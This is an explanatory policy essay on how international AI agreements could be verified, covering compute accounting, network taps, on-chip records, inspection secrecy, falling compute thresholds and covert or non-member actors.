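The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, bases verification on declarations. The owner of a data center would regularly report what its chips had done, including which models it trained or ran, with what code and on what data. The verifier would then have to find out whether these reports are true and whether they account for all the computing the chips did.

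The two checks depend on each other. A cheater who leaves a secret run out of the declaration leaves a gap in the total. If it fills the gap by inventing or inflating a lawful job, the declaration contains a lie that monitors can test. (A true and complete declaration may still describe forbidden work, so someone also has to compare it with the rules, for example by testing a declared model for dangerous abilities.)

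The European Union, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that such reports do not replace checks by outsiders.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work that chips did with the work that their owner declared. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

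unexplained compute = chips × hours × speed − declared work

A site that runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the site would perform 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the owner declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the unexplained 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a training run above the threshold in MIRI's ban.

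Inspectors can count chips, and electricity meters show when the chips are on, but it is much harder to establish how fast they ran. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips use from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of their capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have set it up. If the chips in the example ran at 35 percent of capacity, the total drops to 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the gap almost disappears. An error of five percentage points can therefore hide a forbidden run or make an honest owner look guilty.

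The RAND paper describes three ways to deal with this. One is for monitors to assume that the owner ran its declared jobs efficiently, and ask about any time left over. If a good engineer could have run the declared work at 45 percent of full speed, the work needed only 5.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours, and the owner has to explain the other 1.6 million. An honest owner with mediocre engineers would fail this test. The paper suggests that the verifier could help such an owner improve its efficiency, though this would mean helping a rival.

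Monitors could also work out the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. But a chip's power use also depends on the kind of arithmetic, how often it fetches data from memory, and the weather. Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. In the example, 2 percent of the month's work is 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The third way is to compare the detailed pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. A cheater might run the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and the paper does not establish how well that would work.

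A small percentage error matters more at a larger site. At Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, a 1 percent error amounts to the work of 14,750 H100s, which would pass 10^24 FLOP in two days. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for rules on thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months, near the bottom of that range, would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The accounting therefore suits an agreement aimed at large projects, but is too coarse by itself for a halt as strict as MIRI's.

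### Six layers of evidence

The RAND paper groups the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle answer all the verifier's questions if states built it fully:

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The code and data that the chip processes | Basic versions are common, but attackers can probably break them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Engineers could fit some to existing sites; the strongest need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
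| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signs | Would fit existing chips, but interpreting the readings is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programs | Breaches that employees choose to report | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees give away unintentionally, for example by contradicting each other | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever informants, intercepts and hacking turn up | In use already |

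The nearly ready layers are the hardest to assess for reliability, because they depend on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. These layers would still make the technical ones harder to defeat. Someone trying to sabotage the monitoring hardware might need a chip designer, a technician and a few managers to cooperate, and any of them could reveal the plan.

The layers also differ in how small a breach they can detect. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and network taps might reveal even small jobs, because these record the work itself. Sensors can miss a small job if its effect on their readings falls within their margin of error. A small job also needs few people, so there are few who could report it or reveal it in an interview.

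### Network taps and re-run samples

A design from MIRI shows how monitors might check jobs one by one without reading the owner's data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes putting a simple device called a network tap on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. The tap copies the passing data and computes a hash, a short string that identifies the data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

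The owner sends the hashes to the verifier and keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them. It cannot substitute a harmless-looking version, because that would have a different hash. The data goes into a sealed room inside the owner's building, where computers repeat the calculation and check that it gives the declared result. Usually the only thing that leaves the room is confirmation that the sample passed.

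Random samples are enough because a cheater has to avoid every one of them. If a share f of the site's work is falsely declared and monitors re-run n samples, each covering an equal amount of compute, the chance that they hit at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The missing run in the earlier example was 13 percent of the month's work. If the owner had covered it with false records, 30 samples would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. For a breach that took up only 1 percent of the work, a 95 percent chance of catching it would require about 300 samples.

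The formula assumes that re-running a false record exposes it. But the same AI calculation can give slightly different answers on different hardware, so monitors have to allow small differences, and a cheater might try to fabricate results that fall within the allowed range. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fabrications as an open research problem.

Taps on the outside cables also don't show what passes between the chips within a group. Cankaya doesn't propose tapping those faster links because that would be expensive and could slow the work. A secret model might therefore exist inside the group for a while, but the owner could not copy it out or use it from elsewhere without sending data that the declared jobs don't explain. It is unclear whether monitors can require an explanation for every outgoing byte, since much of the ordinary traffic has nothing to do with AI. Cankaya's draft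 includes a request for other engineers' opinions on this question.

### Whose computers do the checking

Rivals are unlikely to agree on a computer that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

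The MIRI design therefore has each side bring its own computer into the sealed room. Both computers get the same data, and no result leaves unless their outputs match. The owner also watches the outgoing cable through a fiber splitter, which is essentially two strands of glass fused together, simple enough for either side to inspect. A tiny leak remains because the verifier could program its computer to give a wrong answer, and the resulting failure would carry one bit of information out of the room. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

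*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the checking in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The owner would send encrypted data there, the verifier would send its secret tests, and both would see only the results. A few such centers might be easier to guard than a room at every site. But each would handle the most valuable secrets of several countries, and an owner may feel safer if its data stays on site, as in the MIRI design.

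### Chips that record their own work

Chips could also keep the records themselves. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could log each job and sign the log with a secret key. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built versions of it or announced plans to, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

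This gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but only if the chip's owner cannot tamper with it. Existing protections have a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. A state with physical possession of the chips and a large budget would be a much more dangerous attacker.

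Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times that many advanced AI chips.

Designers could go further and make chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless the verifier regularly renews their license. Such chips would also be useless in a hidden site. But a foreign government able to withhold the license could also switch off a country's AI industry in a dispute. The RAND paper mentions a compromise in which the verifier sees each license but cannot block it.

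### How soon monitors could use these methods

Harack and colleagues judge that monitors could not verify rules on data center computing if a pact took effect today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions in which distributed training works well, algorithms improve quickly, and the pact covers secret military and intelligence computing. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years.

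New chip features would take several years, since companies would have to design them and then replace a large part of the world's chips. Harack and colleagues think taps and other devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work. But they write that many questions about the difficulty, cost and time of a tap-based system are unanswered, so several months is probably a best case.

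The 2026 MIRI design has more specific requirements. Cankaya wants the system to be ready within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. For the 100,000-chip site in the previous section, where the computing hardware would cost about $3.4 billion, that means less than $340 million, ideally less than $34 million. Most of the parts are already on sale, but the design is still a draft, published for criticism before anyone tests the whole system in a laboratory. It doesn't specify how large a breach would matter or how monitors should tell cheating from a malfunction. If monitors re-ran a million jobs a day and one in a million failed for technical reasons, they would get about one false alarm a day.

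Little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one family of designs in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group in 2025. Together that is less than half of one percent of what the computing hardware for a single site with 100,000 H100s would cost. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. They included leading figures from all the major developers, as Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, points out. (Amodo develops verification tools, so it would benefit from such a program.)

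If an agreement had to start sooner, MIRI's crude alternative is to switch chips off and check that they get no power. Inspectors could do this with existing technology, but nobody could use the chips while they were off.

### MIRI's list of approved techniques

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require more verification of chip use than a simple cap would. Developers would have to report every run above the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and give inspectors the code. Inspectors, probably using automated tools, would check the code against a list of approved techniques. The list would initially include all the major known methods so that developers could keep using them.

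The purpose is to enforce the ban on research that makes AI more capable. Using a method that is not on the list would be evidence of banned research. A secret team might think of a better algorithm but could not test it at a larger scale on any chip inspectors monitor.

Many ideas don't need that scale. Early research that MIRI cites found that the experiments behind about two-thirds of recent AI innovations used less than 10^22 FLOP. The list would not stop those experiments. It might still delay the use of these innovations, because developers usually want to see a new method work on a fairly large model before they risk an expensive run on it.

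The reporting threshold is also very hard to check at a large site. Ten thousand H100s pass 10^22 FLOP in 42 minutes, and the run would be 0.1 percent of the site's monthly work, far less than the error in compute accounting. If the owner hid such a run under false records, monitors would have to re-run about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An agreement with a threshold this low therefore needs records of individual jobs, from taps or from the chips, and those layers need the most development.

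### What inspectors might learn

States may refuse such checks even if they intend to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is keeping an agreement can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two can make a deal only if some level of access is enough to verify compliance but too little to expose those weaknesses. As Daley (2026) summarizes the argument in *Proving the Negative*, this problem is worst where satellites and spies cannot verify compliance and inspectors have to enter buildings that house both forbidden and permitted work.

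An inspector who checks the size of a training run at an AI data center might also learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites serve its armed forces. The inspection might also reveal how a leading company organizes its most valuable process.

Leaks of secrets during inspections make the agreement less attractive to join. In Gan's payoffs, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each side and an open race is worth 1.0. A government would therefore refuse to sign if it expected to lose secrets worth more than 1.5 through inspections, even if it had no wish to cheat. The leaks do not make cheating more attractive, because inspectors visit cheaters and honest parties alike.

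Harack and colleagues add that the damage depends on how much the rival's spies already know. If they already know everything an inspector would see, the visit reveals nothing new. Disclosing the location of a large data center does little harm, since satellites can usually find it. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although this made the bases easier to target.

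### Between missiles and fermenters

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the severity of the conflict depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's forbidden uses from its permitted ones, and on how far the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Missile silos are easy to recognize and have no civilian purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. These features help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, although ordinary political disputes also played a part.

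Daley places AI computing between the two. The table spells out what that means for each variable:

| Technology | Can observers distinguish forbidden uses? | How integrated is it in civilian industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easily | Hardly at all |
| AI data centers | The building often, the work inside it rarely | Deeply |
| Biotechnology | Rarely | Deeply |

AI data centers are similar to biotechnology in their integration, since the same cluster may be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and analyze intelligence in the afternoon. They are more distinguishable than biotechnology, mostly because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power.

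The terms of a pact can affect both how easily inspectors recognize a breach and how many secrets they see. A breach is easy to recognize if certain chips must stay switched off, but very hard if the pact bans one kind of training run among thousands of lawful jobs. Governments can also keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend, because a purely commercial site exposes fewer secrets to an inspector.

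### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors on the ground.

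The governments could not have used seismographs to determine whether three or seven inspections a year was the right number. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. Three inspections would have had a 50 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven an 81 percent chance. With a single secret test, the chances would have been 6 and 14 percent. Whether any of these odds were good enough depended on how much harm each government thought a hidden test could do and how much it feared spies posing as inspectors.

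Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also use real technical doubts to keep raising the standard for verification. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that nobody knew how well this would work in practice or what other traces the digging would leave. Critics assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater and concluded that no ban could be verified.

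Opponents of an AI pact could use the same tactic by presenting any of the real problems, such as distributed training, better algorithms or hacked chips, as proof that verification is hopeless. Negotiators can make this harder by agreeing early on how large a secret training run the system must catch, how quickly and with what probability.

### Whether cryptography removes the conflict

Some experts think countries can verify compliance with an AI agreement without giving inspectors access to secrets. An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could do this by each running an agreed program on its own private data and showing the other only the result, with proof that it had used the right program and data. Dong's article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing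 a model's weights or data.

Daley replies that better analysis tools help spies as much as inspectors. A long series of individually harmless reports may show how often a laboratory starts experiments or how often its chips break down. An analyst could combine the series with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. The inspected state also has to worry about what future AI systems will extract from records its rival has stored.

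A state that fears such analysis may hand over less data. Its rival would then be less sure that it is complying, and the rival's politicians would demand more intrusive checks, which would add to the first state's fear. In this way, better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach.

The two sides of this debate are partly talking about different secrets. Cryptography can protect the contents of a calculation, such as weights, data and code, while Daley is worried about information such as when the calculations ran, how many there were and how reliably the machines worked. A careful design can hide some of that too. In Cankaya's system, the taps send no timestamps, and the hashes leave in batches or at random intervals. If the parties also did their compute accounting inside the sealed room and released only a verdict, the verifier would learn very little as long as every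 check passed.

Some of the millions of checks would certainly fail, and a failure would bring back the conflict between verification and secrecy. The cause might be a faulty chip or a secret military project that the pact allows, but to prove this to the verifier, the owner would have to reveal more than routine checks are designed to show. Privacy-preserving technology can therefore make routine inspections acceptable to more states, but it does not settle how much access they owe each other after a check fails.

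Daley wants designers to measure how much a system leaks under repeated questioning, and to let the inspected state audit what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole pact when a state is hostile.

It would help if rivals tested the equipment together before negotiating over it. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted them. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or in each country separately.

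*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how governments could turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the United States and China could develop tools that both trust. Its authors include Chinese and Western experts, but they do not speak for their governments. They write that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

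The official talks are far less ambitious. The Institute for Progress has recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. But even the channel for reporting incidents could expose secrets, since a useful report about an accident may reveal what a laboratory was working on. Paul Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

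## Small groups, states that never joined, and falling costs

Inspectors don't know where to find a private group that nobody has noticed, and they have no right to enter a state that never joined the agreement. For now, most of these groups and states lack the chips to train an advanced model, which is the agreement's best protection against them. That protection weakens every year because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

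### How fast the compute requirement falls

If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The sixfold figure is an estimate that Ho, Denain and colleagues published in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

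C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the algorithms are. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate is shaky because k comes from only three families of models. One family gives a yearly gain of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central figure was 9. Older estimates are lower, including the threefold gain that MIRI's proposal relies on. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the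 compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The choice of rate makes a difference of many years for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows when 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored, could reach it by running for a year:

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
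|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.8 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might make a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect.

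All these rates also reflect the work of thousands of researchers experimenting on large clusters, and a pact that restricted research would slow progress. One rough guess in the debate over MIRI's proposal is that progress would fall to a third of its present pace if the 500 most important researchers stopped. At that pace, a sixfold yearly gain would become 1.8-fold, and the compute requirement would take nearly eight years to fall a hundredfold instead of two and a half.

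However, AI is speeding up research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated how large this effect is at Anthropic. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, a sixfold gain would take six months.

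### Lowering the threshold

A pact can offset efficiency gains by lowering its compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, MIRI's ban would have to start at 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. After about two and a half years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the proposal currently leaves developers alone. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than half of one after two years, so inspectors would have to track individual chips.

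Thresholds may already be too high. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. Since June, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for rules on large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, cutting the threshold tenfold would offset about fifteen months of progress.

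In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such agreement, Plan A, makes research public on the assumption that monitors will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. Nesov is right about the wording, but at a sixfold yearly gain, a factor of three amounts to only about seven months of progress.

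Some developers would rather limit what models can do than how much compute goes into them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this number does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what works. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, and give independent evaluators access to the laboratories.

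That could work for companies that cooperate. But nobody can test a model they don't know about, so monitors still have to search for outsiders by looking for compute.

### The frontier moves too

Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. In the formula above, if a developer has the same algorithms as an outsider but a hundred times as much compute, it is ahead by 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so the outsider is about 17 months behind. When better algorithms raise b, they raise it for both developers, so the gap stays the same. If new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, the gap grows.

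Developers with large clusters do not always use them for larger training runs. GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models with less compute. But it could return to larger runs once it had more chips, an option that an outsider with a small cluster would not have.

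Lawful development continues under Plan A, so its members should keep their lead over outsiders. They could use that lead for defense, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before an outsider's model can exploit them. A lead is less useful against a model that can help its owner make a weapon, because having a better model does not make the weapon harmless.

If members halt development while algorithms keep improving at the sixfold rate, an outsider with a hundredth of their compute catches up in about two and a half years. This is the strongest practical argument for MIRI's unpopular ban on research, because without the ban a halt would hold back only the developers who obey it.

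### Research that needs few chips

Researchers mostly have not needed large clusters to discover better algorithms, so limits on compute may do little to slow these discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much compute each had taken. MIRI, where Barnett works, cites this study as evidence that most recent innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP. About two-thirds of the innovations required less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, and about half would have been possible with eight.

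One of the 36 is the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat all their published experiments in under two hours.

These figures understate how much computing power research takes in practice. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, which leaves out failed ideas and most later tests on larger models. If a team tries ten ideas for every one that works, it could need ten times as much. The study also covers only pretraining methods that companies have made public. On the other hand, researchers who are short of chips would probably use them more carefully, so they could need less than the figures suggest.

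Research is also using more computation. Excluding the quarter of innovations that needed hardly any, the FLOP used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. MIRI's limits would then obstruct new research much more than they would have obstructed past research. Barnett still concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

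An outsider does not have to make any of these discoveries itself. If a university team publishes a better training method, a hidden group can read about it the same day.

### What an unknown group would need

Consider a group that wants to train, in ninety days, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table assumes a sixfold yearly gain, H100s at $30,000 each and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it:

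| Start of the run | H100s | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | $960 million | 42 MW |
| In one year | 5,400 | $160 million | 7 MW |
| In two years | 890 | $27 million | 1.2 MW |
| In three years | 150 | $4.5 million | 0.2 MW |

Today this is an industrial project that few private groups could pay for, let alone hide. In a year the site would draw less than 10 MW, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection stops working. In three years the chips would cost less than many houses in London or San Francisco. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the group would still need 1,200 chips and $36 million after three years, so the uncertainty about the rate matters more here than any detail of the group's plans.

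The group would have to get the chips without attracting attention, and the smuggling cases show that brokers can supply several hundred. It might also use hardware that the rules do not cover. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards, normally used for games and design, fall just below the limits in the American export rules. A pact that defined AI chips too narrowly would leave the same gap, although an order for thousands of gaming cards would be hard to hide.

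Skilled people are harder to get. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. A government could plausibly keep track of a few hundred leading researchers, but not of everyone who could follow a published method. The number of people monitors have to watch therefore depends on whether a group is inventing new methods or copying published ones.

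AI agents further reduce the number of people a project needs. Since August 2026, Claude has led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development and had some part in more than 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.2 percent per person per year, a secret project that needed 100 people would have an 18 percent chance of a leak within a year. That chance would fall to 14 percent if agents replaced 26 of those people, and to 2 percent if they replaced 90. Whistleblower rewards would be of little use against a project with ten loyal members.

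But agents also need chips. Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents working at once when it measured its supervision of them, and a group with a few hundred chips could not run research at anywhere near that scale. If the group rented agents from a company, the company could see what they were working on. The group could avoid this by running an open model on its own chips.

### Open models and copying

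A group that starts from an open model, whose weights anyone can download, skips pretraining, the most expensive part of the work. The three Claude Sonnet models suggest how much a developer can improve a model without better pretraining, and Barnett notes that this later training has generally used much less compute, though its share is growing. The parties to an agreement therefore have to decide whether the compute used to train a downloaded model counts toward the threshold. If it doesn't, a group could substantially improve the model and stay within the limit.

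Governments cannot recall an open model. They could stop companies from releasing new ones, but existing copies would keep working on any suitable computer.

Distillation also saves compute, but the developer must be able to query the stronger model. According to Anthropic, as reported by 80,000 Hours, Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, or about 19 per second. The company that runs a model can look for such traffic and cut it off, but it can't see queries to an open model that the developer runs on its own hardware.

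In *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" for how Chinese developers follow the leaders, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers learn from the answers of the leaders' models, but they also use methods the leaders have already proved, buy the same training materials for less, and pick up ideas from blog posts, parties and spies. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese developers' lag would roughly double if they could not follow so closely.

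A pact would affect how much new research outsiders could copy. Under a halt, as in Gan's model, followers run out of things to copy as they catch up. Plan A would keep supplying new research to everyone, including outsiders. Its defenders accept this because open research lets the parties see what the others are doing and reduces what companies gain by racing to discover a better method. But once somebody publishes a much more efficient algorithm, every covert project has access to it, and inspectors can't reverse that.

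### Old capabilities and new ones

All this makes it much easier to reproduce an old capability than to reach a new one. A group trying to match the best models of 2026 knows that it can be done, roughly how to do it, and which open models to start from. A group trying to build superintelligence knows none of this and would have to try many ideas, most of which would fail and some of which might not work at all on a small scale.

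Suppose that a new and dangerous capability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and that a group can manage 10^24. (Nobody knows the true requirement.) If the compute required fell sixfold each year, the group would have to wait about five years. If it fell threefold each year, the wait would be more than eight years. If restrictions on research slowed the sixfold yearly reduction to 1.8-fold, the wait would be about 15 years. In each case, the group would wait half as long for an existing capability that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

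A pact therefore hinders small outsiders much more if it begins before anyone has built a dangerous model, because they would have to work out how to build one instead of copying it. For hacking, such a model may already exist. 80,000 Hours describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and Chinese companies were expected to match it within months. If one of them released the weights of such a model, a pact that limited training would not stop a criminal from using it.

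### The drug cartel objection

In the online discussion of MIRI's proposal, one critic asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels have a lot of money, are interested in unusual weapons and have survived decades of attempts to destroy them. The critic argued that a ban would leave many AI chips without a lawful use and that some researchers who lost their jobs would be willing to defect. If everyone else stopped, a cartel might also see a chance to become more powerful than any government.

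MIRI's side replied that owners could still lawfully run existing models on their chips under supervision, so there would be no glut of worthless hardware. It expected coalition governments to pursue chip smugglers hard. It also argued that few people know how to do frontier research, and that most of them would face strong social pressure not to join a cartel, along with measures like those governments use against terrorist recruitment. It compared the task to keeping weapons of mass destruction away from such groups and conceded that the problem is not trivial.

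The reply is convincing for the next year or two. A cartel could perhaps find a billion dollars, but it would also need a site of about 40 MW, technicians to repair it and researchers who could do something no company had done, none of which a drug laboratory needs. A cartel would also have to want the result, and a business that already makes large profits has less reason to risk building a technology that might kill its owners.

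This argument is less convincing at a later date, for a capability that is no longer new. With 150 chips and a downloaded model, a criminal group would not need famous researchers. Penalties would hardly deter it. In the payoff model, a government that cheats risks losing trade and allies, but the leaders of a cartel already face life in prison, so an additional charge adds little to L. The parties would have to rely on keeping chips from the group and on ordinary police work. Both are harder in a country whose government does not control its territory, even if it has signed the pact.

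### Why a state might stay out

States have more resources than cartels, and some would have respectable reasons not to join. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see a halt as the leading powers' attempt to preserve their advantage. Under MIRI's agreement, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, which would strengthen that suspicion. Many governments also regard computing as a matter of sovereignty. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites India's data center policy and a European Commission plan, both of which present domestic data centers as a way to protect national interests or independence.

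A state might also stay out to make money. If most countries banned large training runs, one that allowed them could attract companies, investors and researchers, much as tax havens attract deposits. Moving the work abroad is not difficult. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

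### Chips and shared benefits

Members of a pact could refuse to sell chips to states that stay out. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project whose chips they could identify. Even China has trouble replacing them. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. A smaller country would have little hope of building its own chip industry within a few years. But if China stayed out of the pact, it could supply other outsiders, even if its chips were worse.

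The threat of losing access to chips has already changed one government's behavior. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, the Malaysian government made companies get a permit before sending such chips abroad. China's purchases of servers from Malaysia and Singapore later dropped by roughly four-fifths. But Malaysia wanted to keep buying chips for its own data centers and had little to lose by stopping their resale abroad. A government that wanted an advanced model for its own armed forces would be harder to persuade.

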